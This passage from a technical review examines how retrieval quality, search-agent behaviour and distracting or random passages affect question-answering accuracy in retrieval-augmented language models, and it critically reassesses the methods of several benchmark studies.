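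That conclusion depends on the oracle, which was any passage in the collection that contained the answer string. The collection held only about 2% of English Wikipedia, sampled by article title, so it had roughly a 1 in 50 chance of including the article behind a given question. Yet 756 of the 1,000 questions had a matching passage, so most of those passages must have come from other articles. Some would state the same fact, but others probably matched by coincidence. Pandey acknowledges that some matches may be incidental and reports that dropping the lowest-scoring 15% of oracle passages changed no model's score by more than a point. If coincidental matches were common, though, that test would have removed only some of them.

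Poor oracle passages would also account for other findings in the study. When the 7B model failed, 24% of its replies were refusals, which are the correct response to a passage that does not support an answer. Another 61% had no meaningful overlap with the passage, as would be expected if the passage were about something else. For the 1.5B and 3B models, oracle passages turned about as many right answers wrong as retrieved passages did, and the difference was not statistically significant. Pandey takes this to mean that adding any text does the harm, whatever its quality, but the result would look much the same if the oracle passages were often no better than the retrieved ones.

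Exact-match scoring adds to the apparent loss. It counted the reply that the Eiffel Tower "was constructed between 1887 and 1889" as wrong because the reference answer was "1889". Looser scoring would raise the 14.6% to about 21%, which is still low. Exact match may also inflate the 41.6-point loss, because a model that gave a bare answer from memory might give the same answer in a full sentence when it has a passage to cite.

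The four models in the oracle test were compressed to 4 bits per parameter. The fifth model, Llama-3.1-8B, ran at higher precision and still fell from 24.0% closed-book to 17.5% with an embedding retriever, so compression does not explain the harm from ordinary retrieval. Llama had no oracle run, so compression may still have made the other models worse at using good passages.

Other results show that models of this size can use a good passage. With gold passages, Mistral-7B reached 84.6% on Natural Questions in tests by Leto and colleagues, up from 46.7% closed-book, so it corrected at least 71% of the answers it had got wrong. Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, reached 80.9%. Those tests favoured the models by using human-labelled passages and accepting any reply that contained the answer. Flan-T5-small, which is smaller than any model in Pandey's study, answered 78.1% of the simple WiTQA questions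 correctly when given a supporting passage.

The finding about ordinary retrieval still holds despite these objections. All five models scored lower with retrieved passages than without them. Three different prompts failed to prevent the loss in the 3B model, including one that told it to rely on its own knowledge if the passages did not help. However, about three quarters of the questions came with no passage containing the answer. The embedding retriever put the answer string in its top five for 24.5% of questions in the two datasets used in the experiment. Pandey reports 16.3%, but that figure averages in a third dataset on which every retriever scored zero. The study is good evidence that passages without the answer harm small models, but weak evidence that these models cannot use better passages.

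The result also does not hold for large commercial systems. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested systems built on OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai products, and a model without retrieval, on 1,000 questions. Retrieval cut the rate of wrong answers from about 56% to between 2% and 3%. Part of that drop may come from refusals, which the benchmark penalises less than errors.

### How loosely retrieval and answers are coupled

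A change in retrieval quality often produces a much smaller change in the answers. Approximate search in embedding retrievers is one example. Comparing a query with every passage in a large collection is slow, so many systems instead link similar passages in a graph, start from a fixed point and move step by step towards passages closer to the query. Searching less of the graph is faster but misses some of the closest passages.

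Leto and colleagues tuned an approximate search to find only 70% of the ten passages that an exact search would return. The share of gold passages in the top ten fell from 27.8% to 24.5% on Natural Questions and from 38.7% to 36.1% on ASQA, and answer accuracy dropped only slightly. Most of the closest passages were not gold, so most of those the approximate search missed were of little use to the reader model.

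When the researchers asked Mistral-7B to cite its sources on Natural Questions, the cited passages supported its statements 55.9% of the time with exact search but 49.9% with the fastest setting. Measuring answer accuracy alone would have missed this loss. The researchers tested approximate search with only one retriever, and the loss could be larger with a retriever that ranked more gold passages near the top.

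When the researchers started with the gold passages and replaced some of them with the closest non-gold ones, accuracy fell much more than it did with approximate search. Replacing half of the gold passages lowered the citation measure on Natural Questions from 75.0% to 60.8%. Recall of gold passages is therefore a better guide to answer quality than the accuracy of the vector search, although neither predicts the result for a particular question.

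In the HotpotQA test described earlier, Irankhah and Arif also compared the 7B reader's answers to the same questions before and after a newer retriever replaced BM25. Where only BM25 had found a relevant passage, the switch turned a right answer into a wrong one for 24 of 143 questions with BGE (16.8%), 33 of 156 with E5 (21.2%) and 19 of 125 with SPLADE (15.2%). Where both retrievers had found a relevant passage, 1.3% to 7.2% of answers still went from right to wrong.

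The rates are low mainly because the reader had already answered about four in five of these questions wrongly with BM25's passages. Those passages probably often lacked part of the evidence, since BM25 found at least one relevant passage for 6,484 HotpotQA questions but every labelled passage for only 2,432.

Of the 79 questions the reader had answered correctly, it got 76 wrong when the passage was missing. This is a small sample from one reader and one dataset. If a stronger reader had been right on 80% of these questions and lost answers at the same rate, it would have lost a correct answer for about 77% of the missing passages, although a stronger reader would also recall some of those answers from memory.

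## The loss when a model searches repeatedly

A search agent can search for evidence more than once. The model reads the question, writes some reasoning and issues a query. The retriever returns a few results, which the program running the agent adds to the prompt. The model then rereads everything gathered so far and either searches again or answers. Many agents can also open a full document from the results. The loop ends when the model answers, reaches a limit on steps or time, or fills its context window, the most text it can read at once.

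Repeated searching recovers much of what a single search misses. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 830 questions that each combine several obscure clues. With the whole question as the query, the embedding retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B put 14.5% of the evidence documents in its top five results and 47.7% in its top 100. OpenAI's GPT-5, working as an agent with the same retriever, issued about 22 queries per question and received five results for each, or about 109 in all. Those results included 79.0% of the evidence documents.

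Repeated search also carries mistakes forward, because each query depends on what the model has read and concluded so far. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) describes a question whose answer is the mountain bluebird, the state bird of Idaho. The clues included the height of the state's capitol, its population growth and its border with a region of a neighbouring country. GLM 5.1 thought the border clue allowed for a state outside the United States. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, reinterpreted the other clues to fit, and answered with a Himalayan pheasant. Kimi K2.6 checked one American state after another until it reached Idaho. The two models issued almost the same number of queries, 38 and 37.

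Kimi's tendency to try new directions failed on a different question, which required finding who wrote a 2020 article. Kimi guessed at details such as the name of a video game, changed direction 54 times and used up its 90 searches without identifying the author. GLM 5.1 found the author first and then checked the remaining clues against that person.

### How high the ceiling is on BrowseComp-Plus

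BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents, so researchers can change the retriever while keeping the agent the same, or the reverse. Each search returns five results, cut to their first 512 tokens. For two models, Chen and colleagues also ran an oracle test, in which the model received all the labelled evidence documents and did no searching. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly:

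| Model | BM25 | Embedding retriever | Oracle | Searches per question with the embedding retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | not tested | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | not tested | 24.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 93.5 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 83.3 | 0.9 |

GPT-4.1's oracle gap is 79 points with BM25 and 58 with the embedding retriever, larger than the gaps in the single-search tests. But an agent's oracle gap includes losses from its own search habits, and a better retriever can't return results for searches the model never makes. Qwen3-32B searched less than once per question, even though the prompt told it to use the search tool, and it found 7.8% of the evidence documents.

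The size of the gap also depends on how the researchers chose the evidence documents. They started from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with answers but no sources. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting each clue. o3 found nothing usable for 124 questions, and the team dropped another 137 because it could not download every page o3 had cited. Fourteen student annotators then checked the remaining 1,005. They marked the text that supported each clue and judged whether the documents together would let a person answer the whole question. If not, they searched for at least another 20 minutes before giving up on the question. After this check, 830 questions remained.

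Dropping 436 questions probably raised the oracle score, since even a searcher who knew the answer could not find the evidence for some of them. But it does not explain the gap between the oracle and the embedding retriever. If GPT-4.1 had failed all 436 in both settings, it would have scored 61% with the oracle and 23% with the retriever on the original 1,266 questions, still a gap of 38 points.

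Searching with the answer already known may also have raised the ceiling, because the documents found this way are probably mostly about the right person or place. A reader can then find the answer without ruling out many other candidates. Ruling out candidates is a large part of an agent's work, as the Idaho question shows.

The oracle also supplied whole documents, while the agents saw only the opening of each. When GPT-4.1 could open full documents, its score with the embedding retriever rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. About 8 points of its 58-point gap with the oracle therefore came from seeing only excerpts, and better ranking would not have closed that part.

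Annotators reviewed every question that GPT-4.1 got wrong in the oracle test and concluded that the documents did contain the answer, so a better reader could have scored above 93.5%. The agent scores may be too high, because the collection is much smaller than the web. When the researchers expanded it to 9.8 million documents, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the embedding retriever but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. They did not repeat this test with a strong agent.

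### Six agents with one retriever

Liu and Zhu ran six newer agents on the same 830 questions. All six use open-weight models, and all used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the same tools and the same program to run the loop.

| Agent | Correct (%) | Average recall of gold documents (%) | Median searches | Runs with no answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0 | 52.0 | 33 | 12.8 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2 | 64.2 | 30 | 38.0 |
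| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2 | 63.0 | 19 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6 | 75.4 | 21 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2 | 78.2 | 22 | 16.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1 | 78.7 | 14 | 9.8 |

BrowseComp-Plus labels about six evidence documents per question and calls the three or so that contain or imply the final answer "gold". Liu and Zhu counted a wrong answer as a retrieval failure if no gold document had appeared in any of the agent's searches, and as a use failure if at least one had. Retrieval failures made up 51.6% to 64.1% of the errors for five agents and 48.0% for Kimi K2.6. In more than half of the retrieval failures, the agent had found no evidence documents for any clue.

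The two kinds of failure are less distinct than these figures suggest. A failure counts as a use failure even if the agent found only some of the gold documents, and such cases were 43.2% of gpt-oss-120b's use failures. A document also counts as retrieved if only its first 512 tokens appeared in the results. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer does not appear at the beginning of any gold document, so if an agent did not open one, its failure could count as a use failure even though it never saw the answer.

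Liu and Zhu count unfinished runs as errors, which raises the share of retrieval failures. Without those runs, the share drops from 48.0% to 24.4% for Kimi K2.6 and from 56.9% to 39.0% for Tongyi DeepResearch. Tongyi DeepResearch's unfinished runs usually stopped because its context window was full. Search excerpts took up 85% of its context, and it had often already found a gold document by then.

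### How much finding the evidence matters

On the 366 BrowseComp-Plus questions where some agents found a gold document and others did not, the agents that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. Because the comparison uses the same questions, differences in difficulty don't explain the gap. The 2.2% also shows that these agents could almost never answer from memory or partial evidence, unlike the models in Joren and colleagues' single-search tests. So when retrieval fails, the agent usually misses a question it would also have missed without searching.

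The 72-point difference overstates how much giving an agent a gold document would help. Gold documents contain the answer, and an agent that has worked out the answer from other clues will often search for it by name to confirm it, so finding the document is partly a result of being right. Liu and Zhu acknowledge that they cannot separate skill at writing queries from knowledge that helps an agent write them.

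They also ran an oracle test, which avoids this problem because they supplied the documents themselves. A single reader, OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered 87.5% of the questions correctly when given the evidence documents for each one, and 87.4% when given only the gold documents. The six agents averaged 59.5%, 28 points below the reader's 87.5%. The gap for individual agents ranged from 13.4 points (GLM 5.1) to 49.5 points (gpt-oss-120b).

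These shortfalls differ from the usual oracle gap because the reader changed along with the documents. If GLM 5.1 reads better than GPT-4o, it would score above 87.5% with the evidence documents, and its gap is wider than 13.4 points. If gpt-oss-120b reads worse, some of its 49.5-point shortfall would remain even with perfect retrieval. GPT-4.1 scored 93.5% with the evidence documents for the same questions, so roughly half of GPT-4o's errors were on questions that another reader could answer, assuming that the two tests scored answers alike. Part of the 12.5% that GPT-4o missed is therefore specific to GPT-4o, although Liu and Zhu describe it as a hard remainder that better retrieval would not fix. The test does show that the documents are enough for most questions, including many that the agents got wrong. To measure how much each agent lost to retrieval, the researchers would have had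 to give that agent the documents.

### Why searching longer rarely helps

Agents that searched more did not do better. GLM 5.1 had the highest accuracy and the fewest searches, and gpt-oss-120b had the lowest accuracy and the most. When agents disagreed on a question, the ones that were right had issued 14 fewer queries on average. Liu and Zhu think this is mainly because agents keep searching when they are failing. The pattern does not mean that searching less would have helped.

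Between 77.5% and 93.6% of searches added no new evidence document, depending on the agent. GLM 5.1 found its first gold document within five searches on 51.9% of questions, and Tongyi DeepResearch did so on 28.8%. By the 25th search, each agent had found its first gold document on nearly all the questions where it would ever find one. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as runs that ended in a right one. Liu and Zhu estimate that stopping after 20 searches would have kept 86% to 92% of each agent's correct answers. This estimate is an upper bound because it assumes that agents would have given the same answers if cut off early.

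More searching can still help a model that stops too soon. In the original BrowseComp-Plus test, Chen and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b, from low to high. With the embedding retriever, its searches per question rose from about 2 to 24, the share of evidence documents it found from 17% to 49%, and its accuracy from 13.4% to 34.6%. Some of the accuracy gain may come from longer reasoning.

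Liu and Zhu repeated the comparison on the open web with four of the agents and 200 BrowseComp questions. GLM 5.1 again did best, with 64.0% correct and the fewest tool calls. Retrieval failures made up 68% to 88% of errors. This share is not comparable with the earlier one. The web has no labelled documents, so a language model judged whether the facts an agent had gathered were enough to answer, which is a harder test to pass than finding one gold document.

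### Blaming the query or the retriever

All six agents used the same retriever, but their average recall of gold documents ranged from 52.0% to 78.7%. The differences therefore came from what the agents asked, how often they asked, and when they stopped. Liu and Zhu conclude that retrieval failures come from the query, not the retriever.

That holds for the differences between agents, but a better retriever can still reduce the failures. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) found this in *AgentIR* by keeping the agent fixed and changing the retriever. One of their agents, while looking for a musician, issued the query "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric", which a conventional retriever matched to video game studios. The agent had just written in its reasoning that it wanted a composer of euphoric music recorded in the back room of a studio. It had also written that earlier searches had identified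 the composer's award as a Grammy. The retriever received only the query.

The researchers trained a retriever, AgentIR-4B, that reads the agent's latest reasoning together with the query. To make training data, they ran an agent on questions with known answers and had a language model rank the results of each search, using the full question and the answer. The table gives accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, in percent:

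| Agent | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-4B | Qwen3-Embedding-4B with a reranker | AgentIR-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 34.0 | 48.7 | 55.7 | 66.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36.0 | 47.6 | 53.5 | 67.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 33.3 | 50.5 | 55.5 | 64.7 |

AgentIR-4B, which is built on Qwen3-Embedding-4B, improved on that model's results by 14 to 19 points. With it, Tongyi DeepResearch also found more of the evidence documents (78.9%, up from 59.9%) and needed five fewer searches per question. About 11 of the 17.6 points Tongyi DeepResearch gained came from the training data alone, with the retriever still reading only the query. The same vague query can therefore succeed or fail depending on the retriever, so a better retriever could also fix part of the problem that Liu and Zhu attribute to queries.

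AgentIR also offers some evidence that early misses compound. In one variant, the retriever read the agent's recent history, including the documents that earlier searches had returned. Accuracy with Tongyi DeepResearch was 60.0%, compared with 59.4% for a retriever that read only the query. The 11.45% of runs in which this variant never found an evidence document averaged 37 searches, compared with 27 overall. The researchers think that irrelevant results from one search misdirected the next. Hard questions would also produce long runs with no evidence, so the run lengths alone do not prove this. But a variant that read the earlier queries and reasoning without the documents reached 63.1%, which is consistent with their explanation.

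Comparisons across these papers need care because the same model and retriever can score differently in each. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B as the retriever, gpt-oss-120b scored 42.9% in the original BrowseComp-Plus test, 49.5% in the AgentIR tests and 38.0% in Liu and Zhu's. The AgentIR team attributes its higher score to newer software for running the model, and Liu and Zhu used a different set of tools. The 11.5-point range is about twice the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.1 in Liu and Zhu's ranking.

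Zeng and colleagues measured how much better ordering would help a search agent, using the oracle that moves passages containing the answer to the top of each set of results. They applied it while the agent was running, so a better result at one step could improve the next query. Average F1 over seven question sets rose from 0.546 to 0.626 for a 7-billion-parameter agent and from 0.440 to 0.558 for a 3-billion-parameter one. The smaller agent gained most on multi-step questions, where its score rose from 0.371 to 0.499.

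The oracle result does not establish Zeng and colleagues' claim that most errors of such agents originate in retrieval. The 7B agent gained 0.08 with the oracle and remained 0.374 short of a perfect score. Some of that shortfall may be due to retrieval, because this oracle only reorders what the retriever found.

### Agents beside human searchers

People make search mistakes too, and comparing them with agents on the same search engine gives a sense of how much of the loss comes from the engine. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduces MADQA, a set of 2,250 questions about 800 PDF documents such as financial reports and government forms. On its 500 test questions, people using a BM25 search tool answered 82.2% correctly, as did Gemini 3 Pro, the best agent, with the same tool. When people received the right pages directly, they scored 99.4%, an oracle gap of 17.2 points.

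People and Gemini 3 Pro scored equally but behaved very differently. People answered about half of the questions correctly after a single query, while Gemini 3 Pro managed about 12% and needed around nine steps to catch up. The people alone answered 54 questions correctly, and the model alone answered another 53. After a failed search, agents tended to try a slightly reworded query. Agents that changed their queries more between searches were more accurate.

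The paper attributes the gap to retrieval because people given the right pages made almost no mistakes. But when people had to search, 64% of the questions that they missed and the model got right were comprehension errors, in which they had the right page and still gave the wrong answer. Those errors also nearly disappeared when people received only the right pages. Having to search and read many other pages seems to have made them worse at reading the page that mattered.

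For the models, the gap is an estimate by analogy, because none of them was given the oracle test on this set. The plateau near 80%, which the paper takes as a limit of current search, is also partly due to the test's design. The researchers reserved 100 of the 500 places for questions that no model had solved, to leave room for future progress, so any model used in that selection could score only about 80%.

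### Whether retrieval or reasoning is the main bottleneck

Researchers disagree about which part of the loop to fix first, and the MADQA paper supports both views. It calls retrieval the primary bottleneck when discussing the oracle gap, but when discussing its error counts it says that retrieval is largely solved for the top systems and that the remaining problem is extracting the answer. The error counts vary widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went to the wrong document on 4.0% of questions and misread the right page on 8.6%, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro went to the wrong document on 21.4%.

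Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, make the strongest case that the errors come from reasoning. They collected 144 questions from three existing sets about fast-changing facts, such as sports records. For each wrong answer, they checked whether the agent had retrieved the evidence, then asked the model again with only the gold documents. If it still failed, they recorded an interpretation error. If it succeeded, they asked once more with the gold documents mixed in with everything else the agent had retrieved, and recorded a failure as distraction. This is the same comparison as the term s* − s in the gap formula, made for one question at a time.

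Hu and colleagues reviewed errors made by GPT-5.4, the best model in their test, and found a reasoning failure of either kind in 88.9% of them and a retrieval or query failure in 27.8%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because an error can have both labels. Hu and colleagues conclude that frontier models mostly fail after they have found the information they need, and that distraction is the larger part of the problem. They cite Jiao and colleagues (2026), who instead identified retrieval as the main bottleneck.

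According to Hu and colleagues, Jiao and colleagues assign each error to the earliest step that went wrong. If an agent missed a document that it would also have misread, this rule counts only the retrieval failure. Hu and colleagues would record both failures, because they add the missing document and then test the model's reasoning. This difference in counting attributes more errors to retrieval in Jiao and colleagues' study and more to reasoning in Hu and colleagues', but it cannot explain the whole disagreement. Even under the earliest-step rule, 72% of GPT-5.4's reviewed errors and 77% of Gemini's would be reasoning failures.

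A larger concern is that the percentages describe few errors. GPT-5.4 was marked wrong on 43 of the 144 questions, but the percentages and significance tests that Hu and colleagues report are consistent with a reviewed set of only 18 errors, and 26 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers checked by hand for outdated reference answers and grading mistakes, which presumably explain why the other answers marked wrong were excluded. The difference between reasoning and retrieval failures is statistically significant for both models, but samples this small are weak evidence about other kinds of question.

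Differences between the questions probably explain much of the dispute. BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find, and Liu and Zhu found that even GLM 5.1, their best agent, failed more often at retrieving evidence than at using it. A quickly changing fact is often easy to find, but in several versions from different dates, and the hard part is choosing the current one. How well the agent searches also matters. On MADQA, the weaker models mostly failed to find the right document or gave up, while the stronger ones made a larger share of their errors after finding the right page. Hu and colleagues diagnosed only their two strongest models, each with a capable commercial search engine.

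Errors caused by distraction are also hard to attribute to retrieval or reasoning alone. A model that answers correctly from the gold documents and wrongly from the full set of results has reasoned badly, but a retriever that returned only the valid page would have prevented the error. An oracle gap includes such errors in the loss from imperfect retrieval, while Hu and colleagues classify them as reasoning failures. Other studies have found that reasoning models lose little to distracting results, so researchers disagree about how common these errors are.

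Their own results show how much the search tool still matters to a frontier model. They ran GPT-5.4 on the same 144 questions with different tools:

| Search tool | GPT-5.4 (% correct) | Qwen3.8-27B (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | 48.6 | 16.7 |
| DuckDuckGo | 36.1 | 31.9 |
| Tavily | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Claude's web search | 43.1 | 47.2 |
| OpenAI's web search | 70.1 | 42.4 |

GPT-5.4 did worse with three of the four tools than with no search. Most of the loss came from 31 questions written for research agents. It answered 17 of these correctly from memory, 5 with DuckDuckGo and 6 with Tavily. Qwen3.8-27B, which answered far fewer questions correctly from memory and so had less to lose, improved with every tool. GPT-5.4's score without search is high for questions about changing facts because most of them concern 2025 and its training data runs to August of that year.

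GPT-5.4 scored 29 points higher with OpenAI's search than with Tavily, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 2 points higher, so better search results alone cannot explain GPT-5.4's gain. GPT-5.4 used OpenAI's search directly, while Qwen3.8-27B reached it through another model that passed on only a list of results. GPT-5.4 may also work best with the tool its developer built for it. Hu and colleagues diagnosed GPT-5.4's errors only with OpenAI's search, so their finding that reasoning is the bottleneck applies to that pairing. With Tavily, GPT-5.4 gave 42 more wrong answers on the same questions.

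## Passages on the right topic that lack the answer

When a retriever returns the wrong passage, that passage is usually still related to the question. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice et al., 2024) gives the example of a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse. A passage on the colour of his wife Joséphine's horse is a distractor, because it is close to the question but does not answer it. A passage on the version history of Android would be random text, unrelated to the question.

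Retrieval errors are therefore mostly distractors, and they are common. When Cuconasu and colleagues tested retrievers on Natural Questions, the top-ranked passage lacked the answer for 70% of questions with BM25 and 75% with Contriever. Random text is still a useful comparison because it makes the prompt longer without offering a plausible wrong answer. If a distractor does more harm than random text of the same length, the difference must come from its content.

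### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, define a score for one passage, one question and one reader. They show the reader only that passage and tell it to answer from the passage, not from its own knowledge, or to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer. The distracting effect is one minus the probability that the reader abstains:

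DE = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

The researchers score only passages that lack the answer, so abstaining is always the right reply. A score of 0 means the reader is certain to abstain, and a score of 1 means it is certain to answer. The researchers compute the score from the probability that the reader gives to the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", which takes one pass over the prompt and no text generation.

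One question asks when the anime series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. The answer is April 2005. A retrieved passage gives September 29, 2007, when a different company's dub began on the same channel. This passage scored 1.0 with all seven readers. When Llama-3.2-3B received it together with the gold passage, it answered "September 29, 2007". A passage about negotiations with Asian broadcasters scored 0.0 with the same model, which then gave the right date.

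The score does not separate right answers from wrong ones, so a passage also scores high when the reader ignores the instruction and answers correctly from memory. Amiraz and colleagues argue that this affects all passages for a given question about equally, so they use the score mainly to compare passages for the same question. The score also depends on how well a reader follows instructions. Falcon-3-3B often answered regardless of what the passage contained, so nearly every passage scored as highly distracting for it.

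### Four types of written distractor

For some questions a collection holds no strong distractor, especially if only one document covers the topic. Amiraz and colleagues therefore had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write distractors of four types:

- A related-topic passage covers something close to the question. For "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", it gives the birth date of his eldest son, Robert Todd Lincoln.
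- A hypothetical passage describes a situation in which the answer would be different. For a question about the traditional gift for a fifth anniversary, it describes Roman couples going on a week-long hunting trip.
- A negated passage mentions a wrong answer in order to deny it, such as the belief that students pay no tax on their earnings.
- A hedged passage offers a wrong answer as a possibility, for instance that the Egyptians may have built the pyramids with a sloping embankment around them.

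Hedged passages were the most distracting of the four on average, and related-topic passages the least. Unlike many related-topic passages, a hedged passage supplies a specific answer of the right kind, and reader models tend to ignore the hedge. One question asked which film features the song "On the Road Again". The gold passage pointed to *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor said that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and Falcon-3-3B gave that film as its answer.

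Passages from real searches were at least as distracting as passages written to distract. The best single source of distractors was an embedding retriever followed by a reranker, with the passages that contained the answer removed. But another method produced a more distracting passage for about 48% of questions, so a test that uses only search results will miss some of a reader's weaknesses.

### When the gold passage is also in the prompt

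Amiraz and colleagues then checked whether the score predicts errors when the reader has the evidence. They paired the gold passage for Natural Questions with either a hard distractor, which scored above 0.8, or a weak one, which scored below 0.2. They tried both orders and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of questions that each reader answered correctly with the gold passage alone, and the points it lost with each kind of distractor:

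| Reader | Gold passage only (%) | Points lost with a weak distractor | Points lost with a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |

One hard distractor lowered scores by 5.9 to 11.5 points, and one weak distractor lowered them by 0.5 to 5.4. The 3-billion-parameter models lost the most. Above that size, adding parameters helped less. A hard distractor still lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score from 81.1% to 75.2%, almost as large a drop as the 8B model's.

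Distractors appear to do more harm on questions that need several facts. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a 2025 paper, reports that a single distractor lowered performance by more than 26% on two-step questions from the MuSiQue dataset, and that further distractors lowered it more. A distractor can cause an error in either step, and an error in the first usually leads to one in the second.

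### Why higher-ranked distractors do more harm

Amiraz and colleagues also compared passages that lacked the answer at different ranks in the search results. The average distracting effect fell steadily down the list, and adding a reranker increased the effect among the top five.

The likely reason is that an answerless passage ranks first by resembling an answer. The *One Piece* passage names the right series and the right channel and gives a date, and a reader uses the same signs to judge whether a passage answers the question. A reranker compares each passage with the question more closely than the first search does, so the answerless passages it leaves at the top are the most convincing.

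Training a retriever to avoid passages that are on topic but lack the answer does not remove the problem. Cuconasu and colleagues tried ADORE, a retriever trained on passages that its earlier versions had wrongly ranked high. Llama-2-7B answered 56.4% of questions correctly with the gold passage alone, 42.8% with one such distractor from Contriever added, and 40.7% with one from ADORE.

These comparisons cover only the passages that lack the answer, so they are not evidence that better retrieval lowers accuracy overall. A good reranker also moves more gold passages to the top. In the search-agent tests described earlier, adding a reranker raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points.

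The same passages tend to mislead different reader models. When Amiraz and colleagues ranked passages by distracting effect, the rankings from their seven readers were highly correlated, and they argue that the effect depends more on the passage than on the reader. A passage that pairs the question's key terms with a plausible answer could mislead any model that relies on those cues. The correlation may also reflect shared training data and similar behavior, since all seven are open models from three families.

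The models do not always agree. For a question about the first airbag in a car, a passage about airbag patents from the 1950s scored 0.95 with Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.0 with Qwen-2.5-7B. The passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II* scored 1.0 with two of the 3B models and 0.04 with Llama-3.3-70B. Distractors built with one model should therefore be a reasonable test for another of similar size, but they may overstate the difficulty for a much larger one.

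### The dispute over random text

Cuconasu and colleagues reported that adding random passages could raise accuracy. In one example, the question was who owned the Millennium Falcon before Han Solo, and the gold passage stated that Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian. Given only that passage, the model answered "Han Solo". It answered "Lando Calrissian" after the researchers added random passages, including one about a novelist and one about Android.

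The experiments used four models from 2023, the largest with 7 billion parameters, each compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Adding random passages raised some models' scores when the gold passage came last, next to the question. With 14 random passages in that arrangement, Llama-2-7B rose from 56.4% to 58.6%. MPT-7B rose from 21.5% to as much as 29.3%, but Falcon-7B got worse. A single random passage lowered Llama-2's score to 48.6%, so that model needed many random passages to benefit.

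The paper's best-known figure, a relative gain in accuracy of up to 35%, comes from a different test, in which the researchers added random passages to the results of an ordinary search. With four passages from Contriever, accuracy rose from 18.7% to about 25%. Posts from Reddit and strings of random words worked at least as well as Wikipedia passages. Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that a model's attention can collapse onto a few tokens and produce poor output, and that random text prevents this. When they added random passages to the gold one, the entropy of the attention scores, which is higher when attention is spread more evenly, roughly tripled. They do not regard this explanation as definitive.

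Leto and colleagues did not find the same gain. They gave Mistral-7B five gold passages for each ASQA question, sorted the rest of the collection into ten bands by similarity to the question, and added five passages from one band at a time. Accuracy fell from 50.7% to between 39.7% and 43.5%, with no trend from the most similar band to the least.

This is a weak test of the original claim because the two experiments differ. Cuconasu and colleagues supplied one gold passage instead of five, and asked for a phrase of up to five tokens instead of a written answer. The order of the passages is probably the most important difference. Leto and colleagues describe it inconsistently, but their main text places the noise between the gold passages and the question. The two papers agree on that order, since Cuconasu and colleagues also found large losses with it. Four random passages cut Llama-2's accuracy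 from 56.4% to 31.1%.

Leto and colleagues also questioned whether similar passages do more harm than dissimilar ones. Adding the 5th to 10th nearest passages lowered Mistral's accuracy by less than a point, while the 95th to 100th lowered it by 1.5 points. But they treated any passage without a gold label as noise, and some of the nearest passages probably contained part of an answer. Amiraz and colleagues removed passages with partial answers before scoring, so their evidence on distractors is stronger.

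Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, traced most of the original gain to the prompt. It told the model to extract an answer of at most five tokens, or to reply "NO-RES" if no passage contained one, and the software cut off every reply after 15 tokens. The prompt also omitted the formatting that chat models expect. With those settings, the researchers reproduced the gain for Llama-2 and MPT. They then changed the settings in steps, keeping the gold passage next to the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under the original prompt and under a revised one, which used chat formatting, allowed 100 tokens and dropped both the five-token limit and the "NO-RES" option:

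| Reader | Original prompt, gold only | Original prompt, 14 random passages added | Revised prompt, gold only | Revised prompt, 14 random passages added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon3-7B | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

With the original prompt, adding random passages helped Llama-3 greatly because it made malformed replies less common. With the gold passage alone, most of the model's output was placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by part of the instruction.

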